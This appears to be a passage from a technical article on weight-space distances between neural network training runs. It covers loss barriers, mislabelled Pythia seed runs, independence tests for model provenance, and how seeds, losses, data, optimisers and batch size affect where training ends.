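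The straight line between any two of these models passes through a region of high loss. The average barrier was 4.93 and the lowest of the 28 was 4.66, so no two of the eight models, as trained, shared a basin. On average, the loss rose from about 3.2 at the ends of the line to about 8.1 in between. For comparison, a model that assigned the same probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

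Their representations were still similar, with a CKA of at least 0.88 in every layer, although the median cosine between raw activations stayed within 0.0042 of zero. Two activation vectors of equal length with a cosine of zero are at a relative distance of √2, the same baseline as for weights. GPT-2's main vector has 768 activations at each position, and two random vectors with that many entries would typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in size. The measured medians therefore provide no evidence that an activation in one model corresponds to the activation with the same number in the other.

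Speck and Shepard also compared pairs of runs with the same starting weights and data order, after replacing a single row of training text in one run. The cosines for these pairs were between 0.82 and 0.96, so the measure isn't always near zero and can detect agreement when two models use the same coordinates. CKA for the same pairs was between 0.94 and 1.00, only slightly higher than for different seeds. Changing the seed therefore removed almost all of the agreement between individual coordinates but little of the agreement that CKA measures.

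The result shows that models can be very similar internally even when the raw distance between them is near the baseline. It does not show that the eight models compute the same function, because two models can have a high CKA and still predict different next words in some cases.

### Runs whose seed labels were wrong

These comparisons depend on knowing that the runs started from different weights, and in one widely available set of models they did not. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a language model called Pythia-160M, and a later project, PolyPythias, added runs of it with other seeds. According to their descriptions, three "weight-seed" runs had new starting weights and the original's data order, three "data-seed" runs had the original's starting weights and new data orders, and the "full-seed" runs changed both.

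Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, wanted to use these runs to learn which shared properties let one model pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated training data. They first checked the labels against the saved weights. Of the model's 148 parameter arrays, 98 start at fixed values and 50 at random ones. At step 0, the random arrays of each weight-seed run were about √2 from those of the original, as expected for separate starts, but at step 1 they matched the original's exactly.

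Ordinary training could not have caused this, because the first step used a learning rate of zero and should have left the weights unchanged. Something appeared to have overwritten the new starting weights with the original's, but the saved file might have been wrong instead, so Tang and colleagues needed to know which weights the rest of training had continued from.

The models from all three weight-seed runs had descended from the original model's starting weights, as unused rows in their embedding matrices show. A language model's embedding matrix holds a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and this one also has spare rows, called padding rows, that belong to no token. These rows never occur in the data, so they receive no training signal. Weight decay shortens them without changing their direction, so a padding row in the final model should point the same way as the row that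 training started from. In all three runs, every final padding row had a cosine above 0.999999997 with the corresponding row at step 1.

Runs with the same starting weights and data order should make almost the same first update, yet the first updates of the weight-seed runs had a cosine of only 0.67 with the original run's. Tang and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients (measures of how the loss responds to each weight) into weight changes. Adam bases each update partly on running averages of earlier gradients, and it updates those averages even when the learning rate is zero. If the software had computed the first gradient at the new starting weights, and then restored the original run's weights without clearing the averages, that gradient would have affected the next update.

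They tested this on a set of biases in the model's last normalisation layer, which were exactly zero at step 1 and whose gradient has a known formula. They calculated the first gradient from each run's step-0 weights, then used it to predict the update Adam should make next. The predicted and observed updates had a cosine similarity of 0.997 in all three runs. The weight-seed models are therefore copies of the original run with a small disturbance at the beginning. By the end of training, at step 143,000, they were about as far from the original as the data-seed models were.

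The data-seed runs do start from the original's weights. Their data orders were supposed to match those of the full-seed runs with the same numbers, but they don't. Tang and colleagues detected the mismatch from the embedding rows of rare words. A row changes noticeably only once its token has appeared in the training data, so the set of rows still unchanged at an early checkpoint can identify the data order.

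A study that relied on the weight-seed labels to measure the effect of starting weights would have measured the effect of one stray gradient instead. It could have wrongly concluded that neurons line up across separately started models, when the neurons were in the same order because the models shared a common start. Studies that compared the full-seed runs are more reliable on this question, because Tang and colleagues confirmed that those runs have different starting weights.

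The final distance would have been a poor check on the labels, because the DataDecide rerun shows that runs with a common start can end up 1.34 apart, which someone expecting roughly √2 might well accept. Checking the weights at step 0 would have been misleading, because the weight-seed runs pass that check. The final cosine and a comparison of the first few checkpoints are more useful. For the DataDecide runs, the cosine of 0.0004 is good evidence that different seeds produced separate starts.

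To replace the mislabelled models, Tang and colleagues trained two new ones from separate starting weights. They also retrained the original twice to get comparisons made on the same hardware. The padding rows of one of these copies had shrunk more than those of the other models, which led them to discover that a newer version of the training software lowered the learning rate on a different schedule. This made the cumulative learning rate about 6% higher, even though the settings were nominally identical.

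Weight distances also showed that another model's documentation named the wrong starting weights. Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce Ai2's fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B, a further round of training on example conversations, starting from the weights named in the documentation. Two of their own fine-tuned models, trained with different seeds, ended 42.6 apart, but their model ended 4,955 from Ai2's. They found that Ai2's version had started from another set of weights in the same online repository. When they used those weights instead, their model ended 15.6 from Ai2's, closer than two of their own models trained with different seeds, which were 47.9 apart.

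### Testing for a common start

The Pythia investigation relied on checkpoints from the beginning of training, which most developers don't publish. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests that need only the final weights. It defines two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if the models learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. A fine-tuned copy is not independent of the model it came from.

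Their basic test takes two models of the same design, A and B, and works as follows:

1. Calculate a similarity score for the weights of A and B. The negative of the distance between them will do, since a smaller distance then gives a higher score.
2. Put A's hidden neurons in a random order, keeping each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together so that A's function stays the same. Calculate the score between this copy and B.
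3. Repeat the reordering T times.
4. Count the copies that score higher than the original, add 1, and divide by T + 1. The result is the p-value. If copies tie with the original, settle their ranks at random.

If none of 999 reordered copies of A matches B as well as A does in its actual order, the p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 499 of the copies match B better than A does, the p-value is 0.5, which gives no reason to suspect that A and B started from the same weights.

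The test works because corresponding neurons in separately started models share a position only by chance. A's actual order therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the best score among the 1,000 candidates. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, neuron 17 in B developed from neuron 17 in A. The two networks are then close in their actual order, and randomly shuffling A's neurons raises the distance between the affected weights towards the √2 baseline. For independent models, the distance is near that baseline before and after the shuffle. The test checks only whether the actual order gives an unusually small distance, so it needs no fixed threshold for how close two related models must be.

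Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-values are exact if neither A's random start nor its training favours any order of the neurons. Standard starting weights and optimisers such as Adam meet this condition. The proof requires no assumptions about how B was trained, so a developer can get a valid p-value for another company's model without trusting that company's account of where the weights came from.

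Random reordering is a slow way to get very strong evidence, because T reorderings can't give a p-value below 1/(T + 1). Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a score whose distribution under independence is known in advance. They take the incoming weights of every neuron in a layer, or its activations on a set of inputs, and calculate the cosine between each neuron in A and each neuron in B. An algorithm then pairs the neurons one to one to make the total similarity as large as possible. If neuron i in A is paired with neuron π(i) in B, and the layer has h neurons, the agreement between their positions is

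$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

This is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if every neuron is paired with the neuron in the same position, and close to 0 for a random pairing in a large layer. If four neurons are paired as 2, 1, 4, 3, each is off by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and r is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. That could easily happen by chance, but in a layer of 10,000 neurons, even r = 0.1 would have a probability below 10⁻²² if the models were independent. A wide network can therefore provide overwhelming evidence of a common start even when most of its neurons no longer match exactly.

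The tests covered 21 public models with the design of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Twelve were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and nine had been trained independently of it. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One of the related models was Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2.

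Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat these tests by shuffling its neurons after fine-tuning. The model would work exactly as before, but its neurons would no longer be in the same order as its ancestor's. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for such cases. It matches the hidden neurons of the two models by their activations, then measures how similar the aligned models are. Its p-values have not been proven exact, but on 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and they were close to 0 for every related pair tried. The test can also compare parts of models that differ in size. Meta made the starting weights of Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify which layers.

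Whether two models share starting weights can be a poor guide to whether they behave alike. Fine-tuning a model to answer requests it used to refuse makes it behave very differently, but the test should still find the two versions related. A model trained from new random weights to imitate another's answers counts as independent, however well it succeeds. The DataDecide runs with different seeds are also independent, although they learned from the same data and have nearly equal losses.

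## Runs from the same starting weights under different noise and different objectives

When two runs start from the same weights, any distance between them arises during training. An experimenter can therefore change one thing, such as the data order or the loss function, and measure its effect. But the runs may also end with similar weights simply because they started with the same ones.

### The branching experiment

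In 2020, Frankle and colleagues introduced an experiment for finding out when in training a network settles into a basin:

1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Make a copy of it.
3. Finish training both copies under different noise, meaning different data orders and different random changes to the images.
4. Measure the parameter distance and the loss barrier between the two final networks.

If t is zero, the copies share only their starting weights, and as t grows they share more of their training. A barrier near zero means the noise after step t was too weak to send the copies to different basins. Kwok and colleagues describe an early unstable period that lasts a few passes through the data. Copies that separate after this period end up linearly connected.

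In this design the noise continues until the end of training, so a high barrier could mean either that the network was very sensitive at step t or that thousands of later differences added up. To separate these explanations, Kwok and colleagues changed the third step. They altered one copy's weights once, at step t, and then trained both copies on identical batches with all other randomness removed, so any difference at the end comes from that alteration. Ordinary training adds fresh noise at every step, so they treat their results as a lower bound on how far ordinary runs diverge.

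They altered the weights in two ways. A "batch" perturbation follows the gradient from one extra batch of images, a direction training might have taken anyway. A "Gaussian" perturbation adds random numbers, scaled in each layer to match the spread of that layer's starting weights. They set the overall size of both perturbations as a fraction of the size of the starting weights.

### One changed weight

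The main experiments used ResNet-20, a small convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps of 128 images to about 89% accuracy. A batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a high barrier between the final networks. Kwok and colleagues restricted the perturbation to progressively fewer weights and found that changing a single weight still put the two networks in different basins. Summers and Dinneen had already shown that one tiny change makes two runs diverge in their predictions, but networks with different predictions can still be in the same basin.

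The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied after 125 steps, 0.5% of the way through training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was still rising at that point and didn't reach its full value until step 500. Halfway through training, only perturbations as large as 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier.

At the start of training, Gaussian and batch perturbations both led to high barriers, so the direction of the perturbation mattered little. Direction mattered more later in training, when the networks withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations. A network that is stable under one type of noise may therefore be unstable under another of the same size.

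The two final networks might still have learned the same features in different neurons. To test this, Kwok and colleagues used weight matching, an algorithm that searches for the neuron order that brings two networks' weights closest together. It did not lower the barriers, and they conclude that the networks probably learned different functions. The algorithm is approximate, so a better order could exist. But it lowers barriers somewhat between networks with independent starts, so one would expect it to help networks with a shared start too if they differed only in neuron order.

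They also compared the networks' representations near the output using CKA, which ignores neuron order. Earlier and larger perturbations made the representations less similar. Combining the outputs of the original and perturbed networks gave better accuracy when their representations were less similar, as one would expect if the networks made different mistakes. The accuracy result did not hold for larger image models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes.

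### Training settings and pretrained starts

The standard recipe used no weight decay and trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps directly along the gradient of each batch. Kwok and colleagues compared this recipe with several alternatives. A setting is more stable if the same perturbation produces lower barriers.

| Change to the recipe | Effect on stability |
|---|---|
| Raise the learning rate over 20% of training instead of 2% | More stable |
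| Use batches of 512 images instead of 128 | More stable |
| Use a network with 8 layers instead of 20, but twice as wide | Most stable of the single changes |
| Combine the wide network with the slower rise in learning rate | More stable than either alone |
| Use Adam instead of SGD | Less stable |
| Add weight decay | Less stable |

None of these changes removed the barriers caused by perturbations at the very start of training. The number of training steps also varied, from 10,000 with the larger batches to 25,000 with the standard recipe, so that each run would reach a similar training loss. Kwok and colleagues found no relation between training length and their results, but the comparison can't fully separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

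In *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found that image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close in parameter space and end up in the same loss basin. This is one reason why averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models often produces a working model. But in 2023, Juneja and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned from the same weights can end up in different basins.

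The perturbation experiments are consistent with both findings. Kwok and colleagues trained larger ResNets on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned them on the other dataset. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from random weights, especially after longer pretraining, and moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than the reverse.

For language, Kwok and colleagues used BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, with saved weights from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. The weights with the most pretraining gave the highest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. OLMo, an open language model with a billion weights, could also become less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems.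 Long shared pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that two runs end in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models had become too specialised to their pretraining text, but they did not test this.

### How well distance predicts a barrier

In the ResNet-20 experiments, pairs of networks that ended further apart had higher barriers between them. The relationship was nearly linear on a logarithmic scale and held across training settings. Parameter distance is therefore a reasonable guide to whether networks of this kind, trained from the same starting weights, share a basin.

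In the fine-tuned language models, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barrier. They suggest that the relationship may appear only in smaller models. But the language models also differed from the ResNets in design, task and use of pretrained weights, so the experiments don't show why the results differed. A distance threshold calibrated on small image classifiers could therefore be badly wrong for a language model.

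Networks can also move far apart without a loss barrier between them. In a 2023 study by Sarnthein and colleagues, a student network started very close to a random teacher network and learned to imitate it. The student moved far from the teacher during training but remained linearly connected to it.

The "butterfly effect" is a good description of how a tiny change can have a large result. In the usual equation for it, which is the simplest mathematical model of a sensitive system, the distance is multiplied by a constant factor at each step and so grows exponentially. Neither the distance nor the barrier grew this way in the ResNet-20 runs.

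### Training one model with different losses

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, compared how a model's weights moved when it was trained with different loss functions. They started from Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and used about 40,000 mathematics problems. A stronger model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong.

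Each method in the table trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights whose effect is added to the original matrices, and left the model's own weights unchanged. All the methods used the same seed, so their adapters had the same random start. The last column gives the cosine between each method's total weight change and that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates every solution, right or wrong.

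| Method | How it differs from SFT | Cosine with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Imitates only the correct solutions | 0.977 |
| RIFT | Weights each solution by its mark | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each solution by how its mark compares with others for the same problem | About 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by the probability that the model already gives it | 0.572 |
| DPO | Learns from pairs of a better and a worse solution | About 0.06 |
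| Online GRPO | Uses solutions that the model writes during training | 0.025 |

Nikolich and colleagues then repeated the training with a second seed and several learning rates. Judged by cosine alone, changing the seed mattered far more than changing the loss. SFT and RFT runs with the same seed had a cosine of 0.996, while runs with the same loss but different seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest.

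The two seeds produced weight changes that were close to perpendicular, but there was no loss barrier between them. When Nikolich and colleagues averaged the two changes and added the result to the model, the loss at this midpoint was only 0.004 higher. By this measure, both seeds led to the same solution.

### Why the adapter's seed matters so much

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two smaller matrices, with a constant scale factor left out here:

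$$W' = W + BA$$

In this experiment, A has 32 rows, each as long as the layer's input, and B has 32 columns. The software fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model starts unchanged. A reduces each input to 32 numbers, and B controls how those numbers affect the output. The seed therefore determines which 32 combinations of the input values the adapter can use at first.

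Suppose that a layer has four inputs, which are always equal in the training data, so that every input has the form (c, c, c, c). Let A have a single row, which is (1, 0, 0, 0) with one seed and (0, 1, 0, 0) with another. Both adapters receive the number c, so both can learn the same column B = u and produce the same output, uc. The two weight changes are

$$u\,(1,0,0,0)\quad\text{and}\quad u\,(0,1,0,0)$$

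which are at right angles. Their average also produces uc, so there is no barrier on this data. An input such as (1, 0, 0, 0) would give different outputs, but nothing like it occurs in training.

The first training step shows why something similar happens in a real adapter. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W. Because B starts at zero, A gets no gradient. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, B becomes −ηGAᵀ, and the change to the model is

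$$BA=-\eta\,G A^{\top}A$$

Suppose G mainly connects one input direction v to one output direction u, so that G ≈ uvᵀ. The change then has output direction u for every seed, but its input direction is AᵀAv, which is v distorted by the random matrix A. If the input has n entries and the adapter has r rows, with r much smaller than n, the input directions from two seeds have a cosine of about r/n. Qwen3-4B's main vector has 2,560 entries, so an adapter with 32 rows gives an expected cosine of 32/2,560, or about 0.01.

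The measurements fit this account. Between seeds, the strongest output directions had a cosine of 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a cosine of 0.07. A also changes after the first step, which could explain why the input cosine is higher than 0.01. A higher learning rate moves A further from its random start, and this may be why the overall cosine rose to 0.36.

The DPO and online GRPO adapters started with the same A as the SFT adapter, but their weight changes were almost perpendicular to SFT's, so a shared start does not by itself make different losses produce similar changes. The cosine of 0.996 is therefore good evidence that SFT and RFT pushed this model in the same direction. However, the calculation suggests that an SFT run and an RFT run with different seeds would not have similar weights.

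### Losses that lead to different weight changes

The low cosines for DPO and online GRPO can't come from different seeds, but the runs differed in more than the loss. DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and about 1,800 pairs of solutions, whereas the other offline methods used about 75,000 solutions. Online GRPO ran for 600 steps rather than 1,000, and the paper gives two different learning rates for it. A tenfold change in learning rate lowered the cosine between two SFT runs to about 0.55, which is a large effect but still leaves the cosine far above 0.06 or 0.025.

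Nikolich and colleagues attribute the online result mainly to who wrote the solutions. All the offline methods learned from the same fixed set of solutions written by another model, while online GRPO learned from solutions that Qwen3-4B wrote itself. This explanation is plausible because offline GRPO, which uses a similar loss on the fixed set, stayed much closer to SFT. A run with matched learning rates and numbers of steps would be a better test.

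SFT moved the weights 2.84 from the original Qwen3-4B, and online GRPO moved them 0.30. Because these displacements are nearly at right angles, the two trained models are √(2.84² + 0.30²), or about 2.86, apart, so the distance between them mostly reflects how far SFT moved. SFT also changed accuracy more on a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 94.0%, the online GRPO model 93.7% and the SFT model 87.6%.

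Nikolich and colleagues also report a sharp barrier between the RIFT and DPO models, which would put them in different basins. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the cosines. They quote losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 along the line between them, and the last is the loss of the DPO model itself. Much of the increase may therefore just reflect the DPO model's higher loss, which doesn't count as a barrier. The loss was also a poor measure of the DPO model's ability, because it was based on how likely a model was to give the final answer immediately after the question. The DPO model wrote long solutions first, and it had the highest accuracy in that comparison.

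### Training on different data

In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) trained one GPT-2 model for 85% of its steps, made 100 copies, and trained each copy for the remaining 15% on web text, books, mathematics, computer code, French, or a blend of these. They did this for models with 51, 124 and 355 million weights. At each size, twenty copies used a single type of text, four for each type, and the other eighty used different blends.

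They compared the copies' displacements from the moment of branching, and also counted how often two copies chose a different most likely next token on text kept out of training. These are the results for the 124-million-weight models:

| Training text in the last 15% of steps | Cosine of displacements | Different next token |
|---|---|---|
| The same single type | 0.90 | 17.9% |
| Two different single types | 0.27 | 39.6% |
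| Two different blends | 0.62 | 18.3% |

Copies trained on the same type of text differed only in their random seed after branching, so the variation among them comes from noise alone. Training on different types of text clearly changed both the weights and the behaviour more than noise did. The displacements of copies trained on different types of text had a cosine of 0.27, partly because of movement common to all 100 copies. When Biggs and colleagues subtracted the average displacement, this cosine fell to −0.05, while the cosine for copies trained on the same type of text stayed at 0.87.

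Copies trained on different blends had much less similar displacements than copies trained on the same single type, but they disagreed about the next token almost equally often. In the largest models, the copies trained on different blends disagreed slightly less, 18.4% of the time compared with 18.9%, although the cosine between their displacements was 0.61 compared with 0.85. The test text covered all five types equally. A model trained only on code in its last steps may make uncertain predictions about French, so small differences in its weights could change its choice of token and raise the disagreement between copies with very similar displacements.

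Biggs and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between the two copies in each of 40 pairs at each model size, including pairs trained on different types of text. In all 120 pairs, the loss never rose above a linear interpolation between the losses of the two copies. Two models can therefore share a basin and still choose different tokens about 40% of the time. Sharing a basin also did not ensure that averaging helped. In the largest models, averaging two copies trained on different types of text gave a lower loss than both copies in only 5 of 20 pairs.

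These models stay close because they share a long training history. In a smaller trial with twelve 51-million-weight copies, the last 15% of training moved the weights by 16.5% of their length. Even if two such displacements were at right angles, the relative distance would be only about 0.23, compared with 1.41 for unrelated weights. Branching for the last 60% of training raised the displacement to 55.9%. It also made noise more important, with copies trained on different text 2.88 times as far apart as copies trained on the same text, down from 4.08 times.

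### Changing the optimiser

Optimisers such as Adam and SGD can take different routes through parameter space while minimising the same loss on the same data. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 124 million weights using several optimisers, including Adam and the newer Muon. They compared the weights of networks that started from identical weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

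Some optimisers reduce the loss faster than others, so Zhang and colleagues compared each model with the Adam model at the point where both had the same loss on new text. The cosine between their weights was 1 at the start, because all the models had the same starting weights. When the Adam model had trained for 1,000 steps, the cosines ranged from 0.77 for Adam-mini, a close relative of Adam, to 0.40 for Shampoo, which treats each weight matrix as a whole. At 4,000 steps, the cosine was 0.53 for Adam-mini, 0.38 for Muon and 0.13 for Shampoo. If two weight vectors have equal length, cosines of 0.53 and 0.13 put them about 0.97 and 1.32 times that length apart.

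Zhang and colleagues use these results to argue that the optimisers do not all follow the same path at different speeds. If they did, models with equal losses should have nearly equal weights, and the decline in cosine is good evidence against that.

It is harder to tell how much of the distance the optimisers caused. These runs used no weight decay, so each final weight vector still contained the shared starting weights in full. In the earlier example with starting weights of length 20 and displacements of length 10, two runs with a shared start and unrelated displacements would have a final cosine of 400/500, or 0.8. A high cosine between the final weights therefore doesn't show that training moved the two runs in similar directions. The cosine between the displacements would measure that directly.

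Noise alone can also drive runs apart. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, one same-seed rerun of a 150-million-weight model was at a relative distance of 1.15 from the original after 1,250 steps. For vectors of equal length, that is a cosine of about 0.34, lower than the 0.64 between Adam and Muon at a similar stage. The two studies used different recipes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some of the distance between optimisers might also appear between two Adam runs.

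### Separating the objective from the starting weights

We can attribute a distance to the training objective only if we know how far apart two runs with the same objective would be. The data-mixture experiment includes this baseline because it trained four copies on each single type of text. The reasoning experiment compares runs with the same loss and two different seeds, which shows the effect of the adapter's random start. The optimiser comparison shows how the weights separate from a common start, but its cosines combine the effect of changing the optimiser with any divergence that two runs with the same optimiser would have shown.

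All three comparisons of weights across objectives, data or optimisers used models with the same starting weights, so their results apply to models that share a start. Zhang and colleagues also trained models with different optimisers from independent starting weights, but compared the losses of those models rather than their weights. After about 2,000 steps, the models had nearly the same pattern of losses across pieces of text, apart from a constant difference.

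The raw distance between the weights would probably have added little to that comparison, because when runs start from independent weights, the distance barely depends on what they learned. Two runs may also learn the same features in different neurons, so a useful comparison of objectives from independent starts would first have to match the neurons of one run to those of the other.

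## How batch size changes the distance

Batch size is the number of training examples a network processes before each change to its weights. For a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer changes, each based on a more accurate estimate of the gradient. Several experiments have found that small-batch networks finish further from their starting weights than large-batch networks. However, this doesn't show that small batches make separate runs end further apart.

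### Distance from the start and distance between runs

A run's distance from its start is the length of its displacement. The distance between two runs also depends on where each run started and on how well their displacements agree. Suppose that both starting vectors have length S, that both displacements have length D and are at right angles to the starting weights, and that the two displacements have a cosine of c with each other. Adding starting weights and displacements, as before, gives these distances between the final weights:

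$$\text{independent starts: }\sqrt{2S^2+2D^2(1-c)}\qquad\text{shared start: }D\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

In the earlier example, S was 20 and D was 10. If a larger batch halves D to 5 and the displacements remain unrelated, the distance between two independent runs falls only from 31.6 to 29.2, because most of that distance comes from the starting weights. The relative distance stays at √2, since the final weight vectors get shorter in the same proportion. For two runs that share a start, the distance halves from 14.1 to 7.1.

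A change in c, the cosine between the two runs' displacements from their shared start, can reverse this result. Two runs that each move a distance of 10, with c = 0.9, finish 4.5 apart. Two that each move 5, with c = 0.5, finish 5 apart. A batch size that keeps runs closer to their start could therefore leave them further from each other.

### A random-walk estimate

The simplest prediction comes from treating training as a random walk. The gradient for a single example differs from the average gradient over the whole dataset, and σ² is the average squared length of that difference. Using the mean gradient of a batch of B examples reduces this average to σ²/B. Each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the batch's gradient, so the random part of the step has an average squared length of η²σ²/B.

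A run that makes E passes through N examples takes EN/B steps. If the random parts of different steps are independent, their squared lengths add up on average, and the squared displacement is

$$\frac{EN}{B}\times\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}=\frac{EN\,\eta^2\sigma^2}{B^2}$$

A larger batch reduces the squared displacement by making each step less noisy and by reducing the number of steps. If the learning rate η grows in proportion to the batch size B, it offsets both effects and the squared displacement doesn't depend on B. If η grows as √B, the squared displacement falls as 1/B.

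CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes take about 39,000 steps with batches of 128 and 4,900 steps with batches of 1,024. The table gives the predicted distance from the start at the larger batch size, divided by the distance at the smaller one. The last column is for 39,000 steps at both batch sizes, so the run with larger batches processes eight times as many images.

| Learning rate with batches of 1,024 | Same number of passes | Same number of steps |
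|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| √8, or 2.8, times higher | 0.35 | 1 |
| 8 times higher | 1 | 2.8 |

The square-root rule keeps the noise in each step constant, while the linear rule keeps the noise in each pass constant. Either rule can therefore leave the distance unchanged, depending on whether the experimenter fixes the number of steps or passes.

### Drift, curvature and weight decay

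The average gradient also moves the weights. If its length g and direction were constant, it would move them ηg in each step and ENηg/B in total. For a fixed number of passes, this drift is proportional to η/B, as is the random-walk distance, so the middle column of the table would be the same if training had no noise. For a fixed number of steps, drift depends only on the learning rate, so without noise the last column would contain 1, 2.8 and 8.

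Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry found in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that the average part of a step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than the random part. The average part can still matter over a long run because its contribution to the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part's contribution grows only as the square root. If the random part of each step is 100 times as large as the average part, the two contribute equally after 10,000 steps.

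The distance between two runs separates drift from noise better than the distance from the start does. If two runs share a start and have the same drift, subtracting one run's weights from the other's cancels the drift and leaves only the independent noise. The squared distance between the runs is then twice the random-walk value. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for a quadratic, or bowl-shaped, loss. They assume that the noise has the same strength throughout training and that every run follows the same learning-rate schedule. Under these assumptions, the average weights over many runs from one start equal the weights of a run without noise at every step. On such a loss, batch size affects how widely the runs scatter around this average path but not the path itself.

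Curvature limits the scatter. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies a weight vector's offset from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds fresh noise. If v is the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction, the variance V of the offset settles where the pull and the noise balance:

$$V=(1-\eta\lambda)^2V+\frac{\eta^2v}{B}\quad\Rightarrow\quad V\approx\frac{\eta v}{2\lambda B}$$

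The approximation holds when ηλ is small. Once V has settled, it depends on η/B but not on the number of steps. Increasing the learning rate in proportion to the batch size therefore keeps the scatter constant both in flat directions, where the walk is unconstrained, and in curved directions, where V has settled.

Weight decay can make the distance between independent runs change in the opposite direction, because it shrinks the starting weights less over fewer steps. Suppose weight decay leaves half of each starting weight after 39,000 steps. At the same learning rate, it would leave about 92% after 4,900 steps. In the example with S = 20, the starting weights would then contribute 25.9 to the distance between two runs with the larger batches, compared with 14.1 with the smaller ones.

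The derivation also assumes plain SGD. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by its recent typical size. If noise dominates the gradient, this largely cancels the effect of batch size on step size. The squared displacement then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and for a fixed number of passes through the data it varies as η²/B. The square-root rule therefore keeps the distance constant, and the linear rule makes it grow with batch size.

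### Small-batch networks finish further from the start

In the influential paper *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using small and large batches, and repeated each experiment five times. The small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as the large-batch solutions. They report only this range, without separate figures for each network.

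The large-batch networks fitted their training data about as well as the small-batch ones in most cases, but did worse on new data. One convolutional network reached 99.9% training accuracy and 80.0% test accuracy with small batches, compared with 99.7% and 77.3% with large ones. The large-batch solutions were also sharper, meaning that the loss rose more steeply around them. For the same network, a sharpness score based on the highest loss within a small box around the solution was 29 with small batches and 707 with large ones.

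Keskar and colleagues suggest that gradient noise pushes a small-batch run out of sharp basins until it reaches a flat one, while a large-batch run stays in a sharp basin near its start. They tested this by training with batches of 256 for 100 passes, saving the weights after each pass, and continuing from each set of saved weights with large batches. Continuing from the first few passes gave sharp solutions and no better accuracy, while later starting points gave flatter solutions that did better on new data. These results fit their explanation, but they could also be explained by large-batch runs needing more steps at the beginning.

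*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same general pattern across 50 random starts, with larger batches typically leading to sharper solutions and lower test accuracy. However, sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can make a solution look much sharper and change its distance from the start without changing its function.

The factor of 3 to 10 may not come from gradient noise alone. Keskar and colleagues trained each network until its loss stopped improving, so the small-batch and large-batch runs could also have taken different numbers of steps.

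Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a different stopping rule, ending training once the correct digit scored at least 10 higher than every other digit on 99% of the training images. With 16,384 training images, smaller batches again led to larger distances from the starting parameters, and to slightly lower test error.

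They were studying generalization bounds, which are theoretical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The bounds were about a hundred times larger with the smallest batches than with the largest. That figure doesn't apply to the distance, because the bounds multiply the distance by the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices, which can also change with batch size.

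The margin rule ensures that runs fit the training data about equally well, but they can still take different numbers of steps. A small-batch run may travel further because noise in its gradients makes it wander, or because it needs more steps to reach the margin.

### Fewer steps or less noise

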